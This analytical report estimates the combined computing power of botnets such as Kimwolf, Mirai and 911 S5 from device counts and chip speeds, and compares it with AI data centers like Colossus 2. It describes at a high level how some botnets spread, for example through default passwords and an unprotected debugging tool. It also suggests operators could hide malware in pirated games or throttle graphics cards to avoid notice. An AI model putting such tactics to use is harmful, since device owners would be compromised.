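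After the Dutch takedown of a botnet in May 2026, the government's cybersecurity center, NCSC (2026), announced that 200 servers in the Netherlands had controlled at least 17 million infected devices. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identified the network as Asocks, a residential proxy service. If all 17 million devices had been online together, Asocks would have been by far the largest botnet on record. But NCSC did not report in its announcement how many devices were online at once or how investigators arrived at the total.

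Proxy networks also overlap, so their sizes can't simply be added. Google calls estimating their size "extremely challenging" and found that operators who lose bots buy capacity from competitors and resell it. Synthient saw several larger proxy companies mixing Kimwolf's boxes into their own pools. The XCPE malware loaded software from NetNut and several other proxy companies onto its TV boxes, so one box could appear in the counts for XCPE, NetNut and others. Google expected the XCPE takedown to cut off at least 10 million more devices, but these did not form one botnet with the 1.3 million. Many of them had picked up the proxy companies' software in other ways.

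### From PCs to TV boxes

All but one of the table's botnets from before 2025 were made up of Windows PCs. The exception, Mirai, infected cheaper devices such as cameras and routers. It tried ten username and password combinations on each device, chosen from a list of 62 factory defaults, and infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours. These devices were easy to infect because many of their makers had barely started the kind of security work that PC software makers had been doing for years after earlier outbreaks. The devices were also often difficult to update, and their owners rarely had reason to check them.

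TV boxes are even easier targets, because some are infected before anyone buys them. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), BadBox 2.0 mainly targets low-cost Android devices without Google's certification and has infected more than 10 million devices. Another TV botnet, Vo1d, reached 1.6 million TVs, according to the title of the report *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing et al., 2025).

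Kimwolf's operators targeted boxes that already carried a proxy company's software. Customers of a proxy service normally use a box to fetch websites. The operators instead made boxes connect to an address that means "this device", which gave them access to a debugging tool that many manufacturers had left open without a password. They could use this tool to install any software they wanted. Synthient examined exposed devices available through one proxy company, IPIDEA, and found that 67% of the Android devices had this weakness. It also found about 6 million vulnerable addresses. A newly connected box could become a Kimwolf bot within minutes.

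The shift suits operators who sell internet connections, as most of the recent ones do. A TV box sits in an ordinary home, and its owner is unlikely to run antivirus software on it. Most boxes are left on, so the new botnets also have more machines online at any given moment than PC botnets with the same number of infections. Some device botnets are smaller, however. Raptor Train, a network of routers, cameras and storage devices that Lumen linked to Chinese state hackers, had just over 60,000 active devices at its peak in June 2023, although it infected more than 200,000 afterward.

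### How long operators keep their machines

Botnets constantly lose machines and have to replace them. During the ten days of the Torpig takeover, the malware infected about 49,000 new PCs, more than a quarter of all those the researchers saw. Mirai disappeared from a device whenever its owner restarted it, so the botnet's operators had to reinfect the same devices. Internet providers could prevent reinfection. At Telefónica Colombia, the provider with the most infections, the number of bots fell by 98.5% between September 2016 and February 2017.

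Takedowns work faster, but an operator who loses a server may still control the infected machines. After the shutdowns of early December 2025, QiAnXin XLab saw only about 200,000 Kimwolf addresses a day, partly because the operators had moved bots to new servers where the company could no longer count them. Proxy companies also closed the hole that Kimwolf had used to spread, which helped break it into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that Kimwolf's sister botnet, Aisuru, kept about a third of its daily attack volume after a police operation in March 2026. The operator of 911 S5 shut it down in 2022, but its infected PCs were still available and came back into use the following year under the name CloudRouter.

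Sality's takedown was more thorough because its bots accepted data from one another. Each kept a list of other bots and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still there. CrowdStrike and its partners replaced the real entries in these lists with their own servers, so nobody, including the operator, can send new commands to the malware that remains on those PCs.

### The most machines under one operator at one moment

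Kimwolf gives the firmest basis for a lower limit. One group controlled around 2 million boxes, so if only half were on at a time, it had about a million available. Kimwolf's software accepted instructions to run commands and write files, so the group could in principle have used the boxes for something other than attacks and proxy traffic.

NetNut supports a somewhat higher figure, because Google estimates that it had at least 2 million devices, and the bots of Popa, the TV box botnet behind it, were always on. ZeroAccess had 1.9 million PCs over the course of a day, but if it followed Torpig's pattern, well under a million of them were on at once.

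An upper limit on the number of machines online at once can be estimated by scaling down the largest reported botnet sizes. Torpig's average live population was about 27% of both its ten-day footprint and its daily count of addresses. If Conficker's ten million addresses were all seen in one day, the same ratio gives 2.7 million PCs online. For Asocks, with 17 million devices, it gives about 4.5 million. Both estimates are high, since a count over a longer period would contain a smaller share of live machines.

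IPIDEA may have been even larger. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reported that the service used millions of consumer devices, and that the network company Lumen tracked an average of about 8.5 million of its proxies a day. If Lumen counted IP addresses, and the daily count exceeded the number of devices by the same proportion as Torpig's, there were about 6.2 million devices. Not all of them were on at the same time, and some may have been rented from competitors. A proxy company can also relay traffic through a device without being able to run other programs on it, so IPIDEA could probably have run a calculation on fewer machines than this.

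A defensible range for the most machines one operator has ever controlled at once is therefore 1 million to 6 million. The best-supported single figure is about 2 million, most of which would be TV boxes.

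## How much raw computing power did those machines have?

The best-supported figure for the most machines one operator has controlled at once is two million Android TV boxes. Their combined peak computing power is about 86 H100-equivalents, which eleven of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers would match. This estimate is based on the chip inside a typical box. For any device, peak FLOP/s is the number of processor cores times the clock speed times the number of operations each core can finish per clock cycle.

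The operations per cycle depend on how many numbers a core can handle at once. The Cortex-A53, a small core that Arm designed for cheap devices, has registers that hold four 32-bit numbers each. One instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products to four running totals, which makes eight operations, and the core can carry out one such instruction per cycle. *Understanding Cache Boundness of ML Operators on ARM Processors* (Klein, Gratl and colleagues, 2021) reports that four A53 cores at 1.2 GHz reached 38.2 GFLOP/s, compared with a theoretical peak of 38.4, when running a program that consisted almost entirely of these instructions.

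The X96Q, one of the models that QiAnXin XLab found in the Kimwolf botnet, has four of these cores at 1.35 GHz and costs about $20, according to CNX Software's *X96Q Android 10 TV Box Shows Up with Allwinner H313 Quad-core Cortex-A53*. Its peak is:

*4 cores × 1.35 × 10^9 cycles per second × 8 operations = 4.32 × 10^10 FLOP/s*

That is 43 GFLOP/s, nearly four times the 32-bit speed of the Pentium 4 PCs that Gutmann assumed for Storm. A better box, the T95, runs four A53 cores at up to 1.8 GHz and has 4 gigabytes of memory, according to AndroidPCtv's *T95 another mediaplayer with Android 10, Allwinner H616 and 4/128 GB*. It reaches 58 GFLOP/s. The A53 has no fast 16-bit mode, so these are 32-bit speeds.

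Ordinary software runs well below the chip's peak speed. When Klein and colleagues multiplied large matrices, the main operation in AI models, their tuned code ran at 5 to 7 GFLOP/s, or 13% to 18% of the peak. The cores could not read numbers fast enough, even from the small, fast memory next to them. Careful programming can recover much of this loss. *The BLAS API of BLASFEO* (2019) describes hand-written code for small matrices that exceeded 70% of the peak on one A53 core, at 64-bit precision.

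Memory is a tighter limit. The X96Q has 1 or 2 gigabytes, and AndroidPCtv found only 1 gigabyte free on the 2-gigabyte version. Klein and colleagues tested an A53 chip that read its main memory at about 2.1 gigabytes per second, roughly 1,600 times slower than an H100.

### Cameras and video recorders

Mirai's devices were weaker still. Its list of factory passwords included six for cameras with chips from HiSilicon, a Chinese chip designer. One, "hi3518", is the name of a camera chip. OpenWrt's *Hisilicon hi35xx* places early versions of that chip in the same family as the Hi3516C. HiSilicon's *Hi3516C Professional HD IP Camera SoC Brief Data Sheet* (2012) lists one ARM926 core running at up to 440 MHz and at most 256 megabytes of memory. The chip has separate circuits for compressing video, but a botnet operator could not easily use them for other calculations.

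The data sheet lists no floating-point unit, the part of a processor that does arithmetic on decimal numbers. Without one, software has to build each operation out of many simpler steps, so counting one operation per cycle, or 0.44 GFLOP/s, is generous. Longbottom measured 0.011 to 0.022 GFLOP/s on an 800 MHz tablet that lacked fast floating-point support (*Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*). Scaling that result to 440 MHz suggests about 0.01 GFLOP/s for the camera.

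A video recorder for security cameras could be faster. HiSilicon's *Hi3520D H.264 Codec Processor Brief Data Sheet* (2013) describes a chip for these recorders with one Cortex-A9 core running at up to 660 MHz and at most 512 megabytes of memory. At an optimistic eight floating-point operations per cycle, the core would reach 5.3 GFLOP/s.

At its peak of 600,000 devices, Mirai would have had 0.26 H100-equivalents of computing power if they were all cameras doing one operation per cycle. The total would be 3.2 if they were all recorders, or about 0.006 if they were all cameras without floating-point units. Nobody knows the exact mix, because Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the device behind only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected addresses. They also found that most bots scanned for new victims at less than 250 bytes per second, another sign of weak hardware. Machines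 infected by Slammer, an earlier worm, scanned about 6,000 times as fast, though slow internet connections may explain part of the difference.

### Office PCs

An office PC of 2010 was about as fast as a cheap TV box today. Intel's Core i3-530, a low-cost desktop processor released that January, had two cores at 2.93 GHz, according to *User:AP 499D25/sandbox 3*, a Wikipedia editor's chip list. Each core could do four 32-bit multiplications and four 32-bit additions per cycle, for a total of 47 GFLOP/s across both cores.

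The typical PC of 2012 was probably at least twice as fast as the i3-530. Walking Randomly's *New Android Benchmark* (2012) suggested that a typical desktop might score around 50 GFLOP/s on LINPACK, which normally uses 64-bit numbers. The i3-530 has a peak of only 23 GFLOP/s with numbers of that size.

By 2020, a core in an ordinary Intel processor could do 32 operations per cycle, because its registers were twice as wide as in 2010 and it could start two multiply-and-add instructions at once. A PC with four such cores at 3 GHz reaches 384 GFLOP/s, eight times as much as the 2010 machine. Longbottom measured a similar 326 GFLOP/s on a mid-range laptop with a 2021 Core i5.

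These figures leave out the small graphics processor built into most office PCs. In a 2020 machine, it might double or triple the total.

### Gaming PCs and AI laptops

A discrete GPU makes a much bigger difference. According to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, the most popular graphics card among Steam users in July 2026 was Nvidia's RTX 3060, a mid-range model with 12 gigabytes of its own memory. It has 3,584 small cores running at about 1.78 GHz. Each core does two operations per cycle in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, giving about 13 TFLOP/s in total, close to the 10^13 FLOP/s used in the earlier examples.

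But the RTX 3060 also has units for multiplying matrices, like an H100. When these multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running totals at 32 bits, as AI training usually requires, they do the equivalent of four operations per core per cycle:

*3,584 cores × 1.78 × 10^9 cycles per second × 4 operations = 2.55 × 10^13 FLOP/s*

The gaming PC's card runs at 25.5 TFLOP/s with 32-bit totals and twice that with 16-bit totals. The 32-bit figure is the fairer one to compare with an H100, which reaches its full rated speed even with 32-bit totals. At 25.5 TFLOP/s, 39 gaming PCs equal one H100, and one gaming PC equals 590 TV boxes.

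Some recent laptops come close to this in theory. Microsoft requires a laptop sold as a "Copilot+ PC" to have at least 16 gigabytes of memory and an AI processor that can do 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the processor runs half as fast at 16 bits, as many chips do, it reaches about 20 TFLOP/s.

Almost all of that comes from the AI processor. *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension* (2024) reports that, with ordinary vector instructions, one fast core on a recent Arm chip reaches 113 GFLOP/s and one energy-saving core reaches 46. A laptop with four of each would have only about 0.6 TFLOP/s without its AI processor. To use the rest, malware would need code written for each manufacturer's AI processor, and some of these processors handle integers much better than decimal numbers.

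| Device | Cores × clock × operations per cycle | Peak, GFLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera of the Mirai kind | 1 × 0.44 GHz × 1 | 0.44 | Up to 256 MB |
| Video recorder | 1 × 0.66 GHz × 8 | 5.3 | Up to 512 MB |
| TV box (X96Q) | 4 × 1.35 GHz × 8 | 43 | 1 or 2 GB |
| TV box (T95) | 4 × 1.8 GHz × 8 | 58 | 4 GB |
| Office PC, 2010 | 2 × 2.93 GHz × 8 | 47 | 4 GB (assumed) |
| Office PC, 2020 | 4 × 3 GHz × 32 | 384 | 8 GB (assumed) |
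| AI laptop | Half of Microsoft's 8-bit minimum | About 20,000 | 16 GB, shared |
| Gaming PC (RTX 3060) | 3,584 × 1.78 GHz × 4 | 25,500 | 12 GB on the card |

Each figure in the peak column is also the computing power of a million such devices in H100-equivalents, because a million devices at 1 GFLOP/s each add up to 10^15 FLOP/s, or one H100-equivalent. Home routers also vary in speed, and the estimate for Mirai assumes that their speeds fall between those of cameras and recorders.

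### The botnets in H100-equivalents

The next table multiplies these speeds by the botnet sizes. It uses the X96Q's speed for TV boxes and assumes none of the PCs had a discrete GPU. The headline figure for BadBox 2.0 is from Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

| Botnet | Assumed device | Headline count | H100-equivalents | Count online at once | H100-equivalents |
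|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Office PC, 2010 | 10 million addresses | 470 | At most 2.7 million | 130 |
| BredoLab, 2010 | Office PC, 2010 | 30 million infections | 1,400 | Unknown | |
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | Office PC, 2010 | 1.9 million in a day | 89 | Under 1 million | Under 47 |
| Mirai, 2016 | Camera | 600,000, several operators | 0.26 | 200,000 to 300,000, mostly one operator | 0.09 to 0.13 |
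| 911 S5, to 2022 | Office PC, 2010 or 2020 | 19 million addresses | 890 to 7,300 | 200,000 | 9 to 77 |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | TV box | 10 million | 430 | Unknown | |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | TV box | 2 million | 86 | About 1 million | 43 |
| NetNut, 2026 | TV box | 2 million | 86 | About 2 million | 86 |
| XCPE, 2026 | TV box | 1.3 million | 56 | Unknown | |

The largest value, 7,300 H100-equivalents for 911 S5, is the least meaningful because it treats every address seen over the botnet's whole life as a modern PC that was always on. Counting only the addresses available at one time reduces the total to between 9 and 77. The 200,000 Storm PCs online in July 2007 had 2.2 H100-equivalents. A botnet of the same size therefore became 4 to 35 times as powerful just because people bought newer PCs.

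The table could understate XCPE's computing power. Krebs on Security reported that the same malware turned up in karaoke machines, telehealth devices and digital signs. If the other 10 million devices that the takedown probably cut off were all as fast as an X96Q, they would add 430 H100-equivalents, but they did not belong to a single botnet.

Asocks is missing from the table because the Dutch authorities described its 17 million devices only as a mixture of computers, phones, routers and cameras, and its computing power can't be usefully estimated without the number of each. The total would be about 7 H100-equivalents if they were all cameras like those in Mirai, and 6,500 if they were all office PCs from 2020.

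### How a few graphics cards change the total

Botnets made up entirely of Windows PCs have a similar problem. A gaming PC with a mid-range graphics card is as fast as 66 office PCs from 2020, so if only 1.5% of the machines have such a card, those cards supply half the botnet's computing power.

The best-known source on how common discrete GPUs are is Valve's monthly survey of Steam users. In July 2025, Nvidia made more than 73% of the graphics processors in the survey, AMD 17.8% and Intel 7.8%, according to Generación Xbox. Nearly all Nvidia processors in PCs are discrete GPUs, so roughly three quarters of the surveyed machines had one. If 911 S5's 200,000 PCs had matched the survey, and each Nvidia card had been an RTX 3060, the botnet would have had the computing power of about 3,700 H100s.

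That is almost certainly far too high, because graphics cards are much more common among gamers than among PC owners in general. The survey leaves out most office and school PCs, and old family computers that nobody uses for games. It is also voluntary, so even the figures for gamers may be skewed.

The survey's memory figures may also be unreliable. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* reported that 25.9% of the machines surveyed in July 2026 had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, slightly more than had 8. But HotHardware found this hard to reconcile with the survey's list of graphics cards. The most popular card available with 16 gigabytes, the RTX 5060 Ti, had a share of only 2.4%, and some of those cards have 8. HotHardware guessed that the survey was counting ordinary memory that a built-in graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer. Probably fewer than a quarter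 of infected PCs, then, would have 16 gigabytes of dedicated graphics memory.

PC shipment figures are a better starting point for the general population because they include machines bought by companies and schools. But shipments cover only new PCs, and infected PCs are often old. As Gutmann argued in objecting to Microsoft's count of Storm infections, malware survives best on computers that don't get updates. It is reasonable to assume that about 10% of infected PCs have a graphics card as good as an RTX 3060, though the true share could easily be a few times higher or lower.

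The next table shows how much this assumption matters for 200,000 PCs online at once. In it, every PC without a graphics card is an office PC from 2020.

| Share of PCs with an RTX 3060 | H100-equivalents | Portion supplied by the cards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0% |
| 1% | 127 | 40% |
| 10% | 579 | 88% |
| 73%, as in the Steam survey | 3,744 | 99% |

At 10%, the average PC would have 2.9 TFLOP/s, but nine in ten machines in the botnet would have about an eighth of that, and the rest would have nearly nine times the average. An operator who wanted computing power could ignore the slower 180,000 of the 200,000 machines and lose only 12% of the total.

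Graphics cards change the result less for botnets of around 2010. The first consumer cards to reach 1 TFLOP/s came out in 2008, and most people had slower cards. If a tenth of the PCs had a card with half that speed, the botnet's total would roughly double.

### One million gaming PCs

A botnet of a million gaming PCs, each with an RTX 3060, would have a combined peak of 25,500 H100-equivalents if all of them were on at once. Ten million TV boxes would have a peak of 430, so the gaming botnet would be 59 times as powerful with a tenth as many machines. Matching it would take 590 million TV boxes or 58 billion cameras like those Mirai infected.

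The counts in the botnet table range from 200,000 to 30 million, a factor of 150. The device speeds range from 0.44 to 25,500 GFLOP/s, a factor of 58,000. Knowing which devices a botnet infected therefore narrows down its computing power much more than knowing how many it infected.

None of the botnets in the table came close to this hypothetical botnet of a million gaming PCs. If a tenth of infected PCs had a suitable graphics card, the operator would need 10 million PCs online. At Torpig's ratio of 27% online, that means about 37 million infected PCs, more than BredoLab infected over its whole life. An operator could raise the share with suitable cards by hiding malware in pirated games or cheating software, which mostly attract people with good graphics cards.

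The total also falls if the gaming PCs are online only when their owners use them. If 27% of a million infected PCs were online, the operator would have about 6,900 H100-equivalents. Using only 40% of each card to avoid attention would reduce that to roughly 2,750. This is still far more than any botnet in the table had online at once, assuming, as the table does, that the machines in those botnets had no discrete GPUs.

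### How far off the estimates could be

The estimates for TV boxes are the most reliable because so many of the boxes use similar chips. The X96Q and the T95 differ in computing power by only a third. Leaving out the boxes' small graphics processors might halve the estimate, but the number of boxes affects it more. A million X96Qs would provide 43 H100-equivalents, and 6 million T95s would provide about 700 with their graphics processors included.

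Estimates for PC botnets are much less certain. 911 S5's 200,000 PCs would equal 9 H100s if they were all office machines from 2010, and about 1,100 if they were office machines from 2020 and a fifth also had an RTX 3060. The age of the PCs accounts for a factor of 8 in that range, and the share with graphics cards accounts for a factor of 14.

Graphics cards could also change the upper limit for all botnets. The limit of 6 million machines online at once came mainly from IPIDEA, whose exact mix of devices is unknown. If 1% of those 6 million were gaming PCs, those 60,000 PCs would have about 1,500 H100-equivalents of computing power, six times as much as the other 99% would have if they were all X96Q boxes.

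## How large are AI clusters, and how do botnets compare on paper?

Two million Android TV boxes, the best-supported size for the largest botnet, have a combined peak of 86 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, has about 17,000 times as much. SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX, owns it. These are the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database as of early December 2026:

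| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

IT power is the most power the computing equipment can draw, not counting cooling. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing, because Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest chips.

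### How Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site holds, so Epoch AI usually works backward from the heat that the chips give off. Its analysts buy high-resolution satellite images and count the cooling units on and around each building, and the fans on each unit. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the analysts divide by an allowance for these:

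*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Data centers also need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the paperwork usually includes the generators' capacity. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch had six sources of evidence, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

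Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch assumes that the site holds whatever chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to one of China's largest AI sites. It identified four buildings with dense cooling equipment and a total IT power of 286 megawatts. Water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that buildings were running, and the paper concluded that three of the four were. From Huawei's chip sales, it estimated that those three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 chips of an older model, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence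 interval 36,000 to 141,000).

Epoch's power estimates are usually closer than that, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, although the cooling model could in principle be wrong by a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch once estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. If Epoch has the right chips for Colossus 2 but is wrong about its power by a factor of 1.4, the site has between 1.05 and 2.07 million H100-equivalents. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with a botnet 17,000 times smaller.

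### How fast the clusters are growing

SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, took the record in 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record had doubled every seven months since then. The latest figure for Colossus 2 fits this trend. It is nearly 15 times the Colossus 1 figure, or just under four doublings in 27 months.

AI clusters are growing so fast that figures go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, below New Carlisle. A month later, Epoch's estimate was 300 megawatts higher. At the site's average computing power per megawatt, 300 megawatts supports about 355,000 H100-equivalents, so the increase alone was about 4,000 times the computing power of the two million TV boxes.

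The world has far more AI chips than any one site holds. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Epoch AI has since found that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that growth rate held throughout 2026, the year's sales would add about 33 million and bring the total to roughly 50 million. Colossus 2 would then have about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

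### Sites, companies and training runs

The largest job running at a site may use only part of its computing power. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example, and any of them may divide its share among many tasks. A company's total across sites can also be much larger than any single site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest single site at that time had 470,000.

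Only a small part of that total goes into training a company's flagship model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run models for users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's computing power.

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is more than 8,000 times the compute in the earlier example of a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and training newer models has probably taken more compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

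If Colossus 2 worked on nothing else and reached 40% of its peak, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days:

*5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (1.475 × 10^21 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 850,000 seconds*

A training run ten times as large as Grok 4's would take the cluster a little over three months. Two million TV boxes running at their theoretical peak, with no time lost to slow connections, would need 184 years to train Grok 4 and more than 1,800 years for the larger run.

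### The botnets against Colossus 2

The next table shows Colossus 2's peak computing power divided by that of each botnet. The botnet peaks are based on the device speeds estimated earlier and the assumption that no PC had a discrete GPU. Storm's headline number is Sergeant's figure of 50 million PCs, and its number online at once is Enright's count for July 2007.

| Botnet | Colossus 2 as a multiple of the headline size | Colossus 2 as a multiple of the machines online at once |
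|---|---|---|
| Storm, 2007 | 2,600 | 660,000 |
| Conficker, 2009 | 3,100 | At least 11,000 |
| BredoLab, 2010 | 1,050 | Unknown |
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | 17,000 | More than 31,000 |
| Mirai, 2016 | 5.6 million | 11 to 17 million |
| 911 S5, to 2022 | 200 to 1,700 | 19,000 to 160,000 |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | 3,400 | Unknown |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| NetNut, 2026 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| XCPE, 2026 | 26,000 | Unknown |

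Colossus 2 has at least 200 times as much computing power as even the most generous botnet entry, which is based on 911 S5's 19 million addresses. It has more than 10,000 times as much as any botnet measured by the number of machines online at once.

Graphics cards could narrow the gap. If a tenth of the 200,000 PCs that 911 S5 had available at one time had an RTX 3060, Colossus 2 would be about 2,500 times as powerful as the botnet. The most favorable case for a botnet that the evidence allows is probably 6 million devices online at once, of which 1% are gaming PCs and the rest are TV boxes. That botnet would have about 1,800 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 would have about 800 times as many.

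Even a training run that used only a tenth of Colossus 2 would have 1,700 times the peak computing power of NetNut. These ratios compare theoretical peaks, but the real gap for training is wider because a botnet's machines lack the fast links that connect a data center's chips.

### From BlueGene/L to Colossus 2

In July 2007, the Storm PCs online at one time had about three times the peak performance of BlueGene/L, then the top supercomputer. NetNut is far more powerful than Storm was, but it has only 1/17,000 of the peak performance of Colossus 2. The largest botnet's power relative to the largest machine of its day has therefore fallen by a factor of about 50,000.

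Between 2007 and 2026, botnets grew by a factor of 77, from Storm's 1.12 PFLOP/s to NetNut's 86 PFLOP/s. The largest machine grew by a factor of 4 million, from 0.367 PFLOP/s to Colossus 2's 1.475 million PFLOP/s, so its growth factor was about 50,000 times that of botnets. Part of this difference comes from lower precision. The 2007 figures are for 64-bit numbers. The Colossus 2 figure is for 16-bit numbers, which chips can process at least four times as fast, while the figure for NetNut's TV boxes is for 32-bit numbers, which are only about twice as fast. Correcting for precision would cut the 50,000 by at least half, which still leaves a very large difference.

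Spending explains much of the remaining difference. Epoch's rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including buildings, so Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Two million X96Q boxes at $20 each cost their owners $40 million. SpaceXAI got 17,000 times the computing power for about 1,200 times the money.

Most of the gap between botnets and today's AI clusters has opened since September 2024. The largest site then had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and two million TV boxes would have had about 1/1,200 of its peak computing power. Data centers have since grown enough to widen the ratio by a factor of nearly 15, so an old comparison can be badly wrong even if its estimate of the botnet is right.

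### How many gaming PCs would match Colossus 2

A gaming PC with an RTX 3060 has a peak of 25.5 TFLOP/s, so the number needed is:

*1.475 × 10^21 FLOP/s ÷ 2.55 × 10^13 FLOP/s per PC ≈ 58 million PCs*

If Epoch's estimate for the site is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number of PCs needed could be anywhere from 41 to 81 million. All of them would have to be on at the same time, with their graphics cards at full load. BredoLab infected about half as many PCs, 30 million, over its whole life, and most of those would have been much slower.

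An operator who wanted to keep the machines would need many more. If 27% were online at a time, as with Torpig, and the operator used only 40% of each graphics card, matching Colossus 2 would take about 535 million infected gaming PCs. It would take 3.8 billion office PCs from 2020 without graphics cards, all switched on and working at their peak. It would take 34 billion X96Q boxes, or about four for every person on Earth.

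These numbers will rise as data centers grow. In June, Epoch forecast that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, which would equal 137 million gaming PCs.

### Why a gigawatt of PCs does so much less

A botnet of ten million PCs that draw 100 watts each uses a gigawatt, about 80% of the IT power of Colossus 2, but can do far less arithmetic. If they are office PCs from 2010, their combined peak is 470 H100-equivalents, about 3,100 times less than that of Colossus 2. If they are from 2020, their peak is 3,840 H100-equivalents, or 384 times less.

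The reason is how much arithmetic each machine does per joule of energy. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP per joule. In the next table, the power figures for home devices are assumptions for a whole machine at full load. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the H100's power as 700 watts.

| Hardware | Power | Billion FLOP per joule, at peak | Colossus 2 as a multiple |
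|---|---|---|---|
| Office PC, 2010 | 100 W | 0.47 | 2,500 |
| Office PC, 2020 | 100 W | 3.8 | 310 |
| TV box (X96Q) | 5 W | 8.6 | 140 |
| Gaming PC (RTX 3060) | 300 W | 85 | 14 |
| H100 chip alone | 700 W | 1,430 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 | 1 |

The figure for Colossus 2 includes chips, servers and networks, but not cooling. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to a site's power use, which would lower Colossus 2's efficiency by up to a third.

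An ordinary processor uses much of its energy on things other than arithmetic. It has to decode each instruction, fetch the numbers and store the result, and a core in an office PC from 2020 does at most 16 operations per instruction. Each of an H100's matrix units does 1,024 operations per clock cycle, so the energy used for these other steps is divided among far more operations. The matrix units also reuse each number many times after reading it, which saves the energy of moving it again, and multiplying 16-bit numbers takes less energy than multiplying 32-bit ones. A PC's 100 watts also has to run its memory, disk and fans.

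At 5 watts each, NetNut's two million boxes draw about 10 megawatts, 125 times less than Colossus 2. They also do about 140 times less arithmetic per joule. Multiplying these two factors gives the 17,000-fold gap in computing power.

The 58 million gaming PCs that would match Colossus 2 would draw about 17 gigawatts at 300 watts each. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts, and the 99 data centers in Epoch's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. A botnet operator doesn't pay for this electricity, but the inefficiency means the operator needs far more machines to do the same work.

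The largest data centers are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024, the record for a single site's electrical power has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven, which implies about 40% more computing per watt each year. A botnet's hardware improves only when people replace their devices or the operator infects better ones.

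## How much computing power has been extracted from scattered home computers?

Criminals who mine cryptocurrency and scientists who run volunteer computing projects have both used hundreds of thousands of home computers. Their results suggest that a botnet operator could use only about 1% to 15% of the infected machines' combined peak speed for useful work. The comparisons with AI clusters so far have all used peak speeds.

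A cryptocurrency miner runs a batch of recent transactions through a hash function, which turns any input into a seemingly random number, and wins new coins if the result is below a target. Otherwise, the miner changes one number in the input and tries again. Each guess is independent, so the bots' hash rates (guesses per second) add up. Most miners join a pool, which divides its winnings by how much work each member did. Some pools publish their members' hash rates, and anyone can look up Bitcoin payments, so researchers can estimate a botnet's output without access to its machines.

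### Bitcoin botnets, 2011 to 2013

Huang's (2017) dissertation, which reprints the full Botcoin study, describes how the team collected more than 2,000 programs that secretly mined bitcoins. The team extracted pool accounts and payment addresses from them, asked pool operators about the accounts, and traced the payments. It identified ten botnet operations, which had earned at least $118,000.

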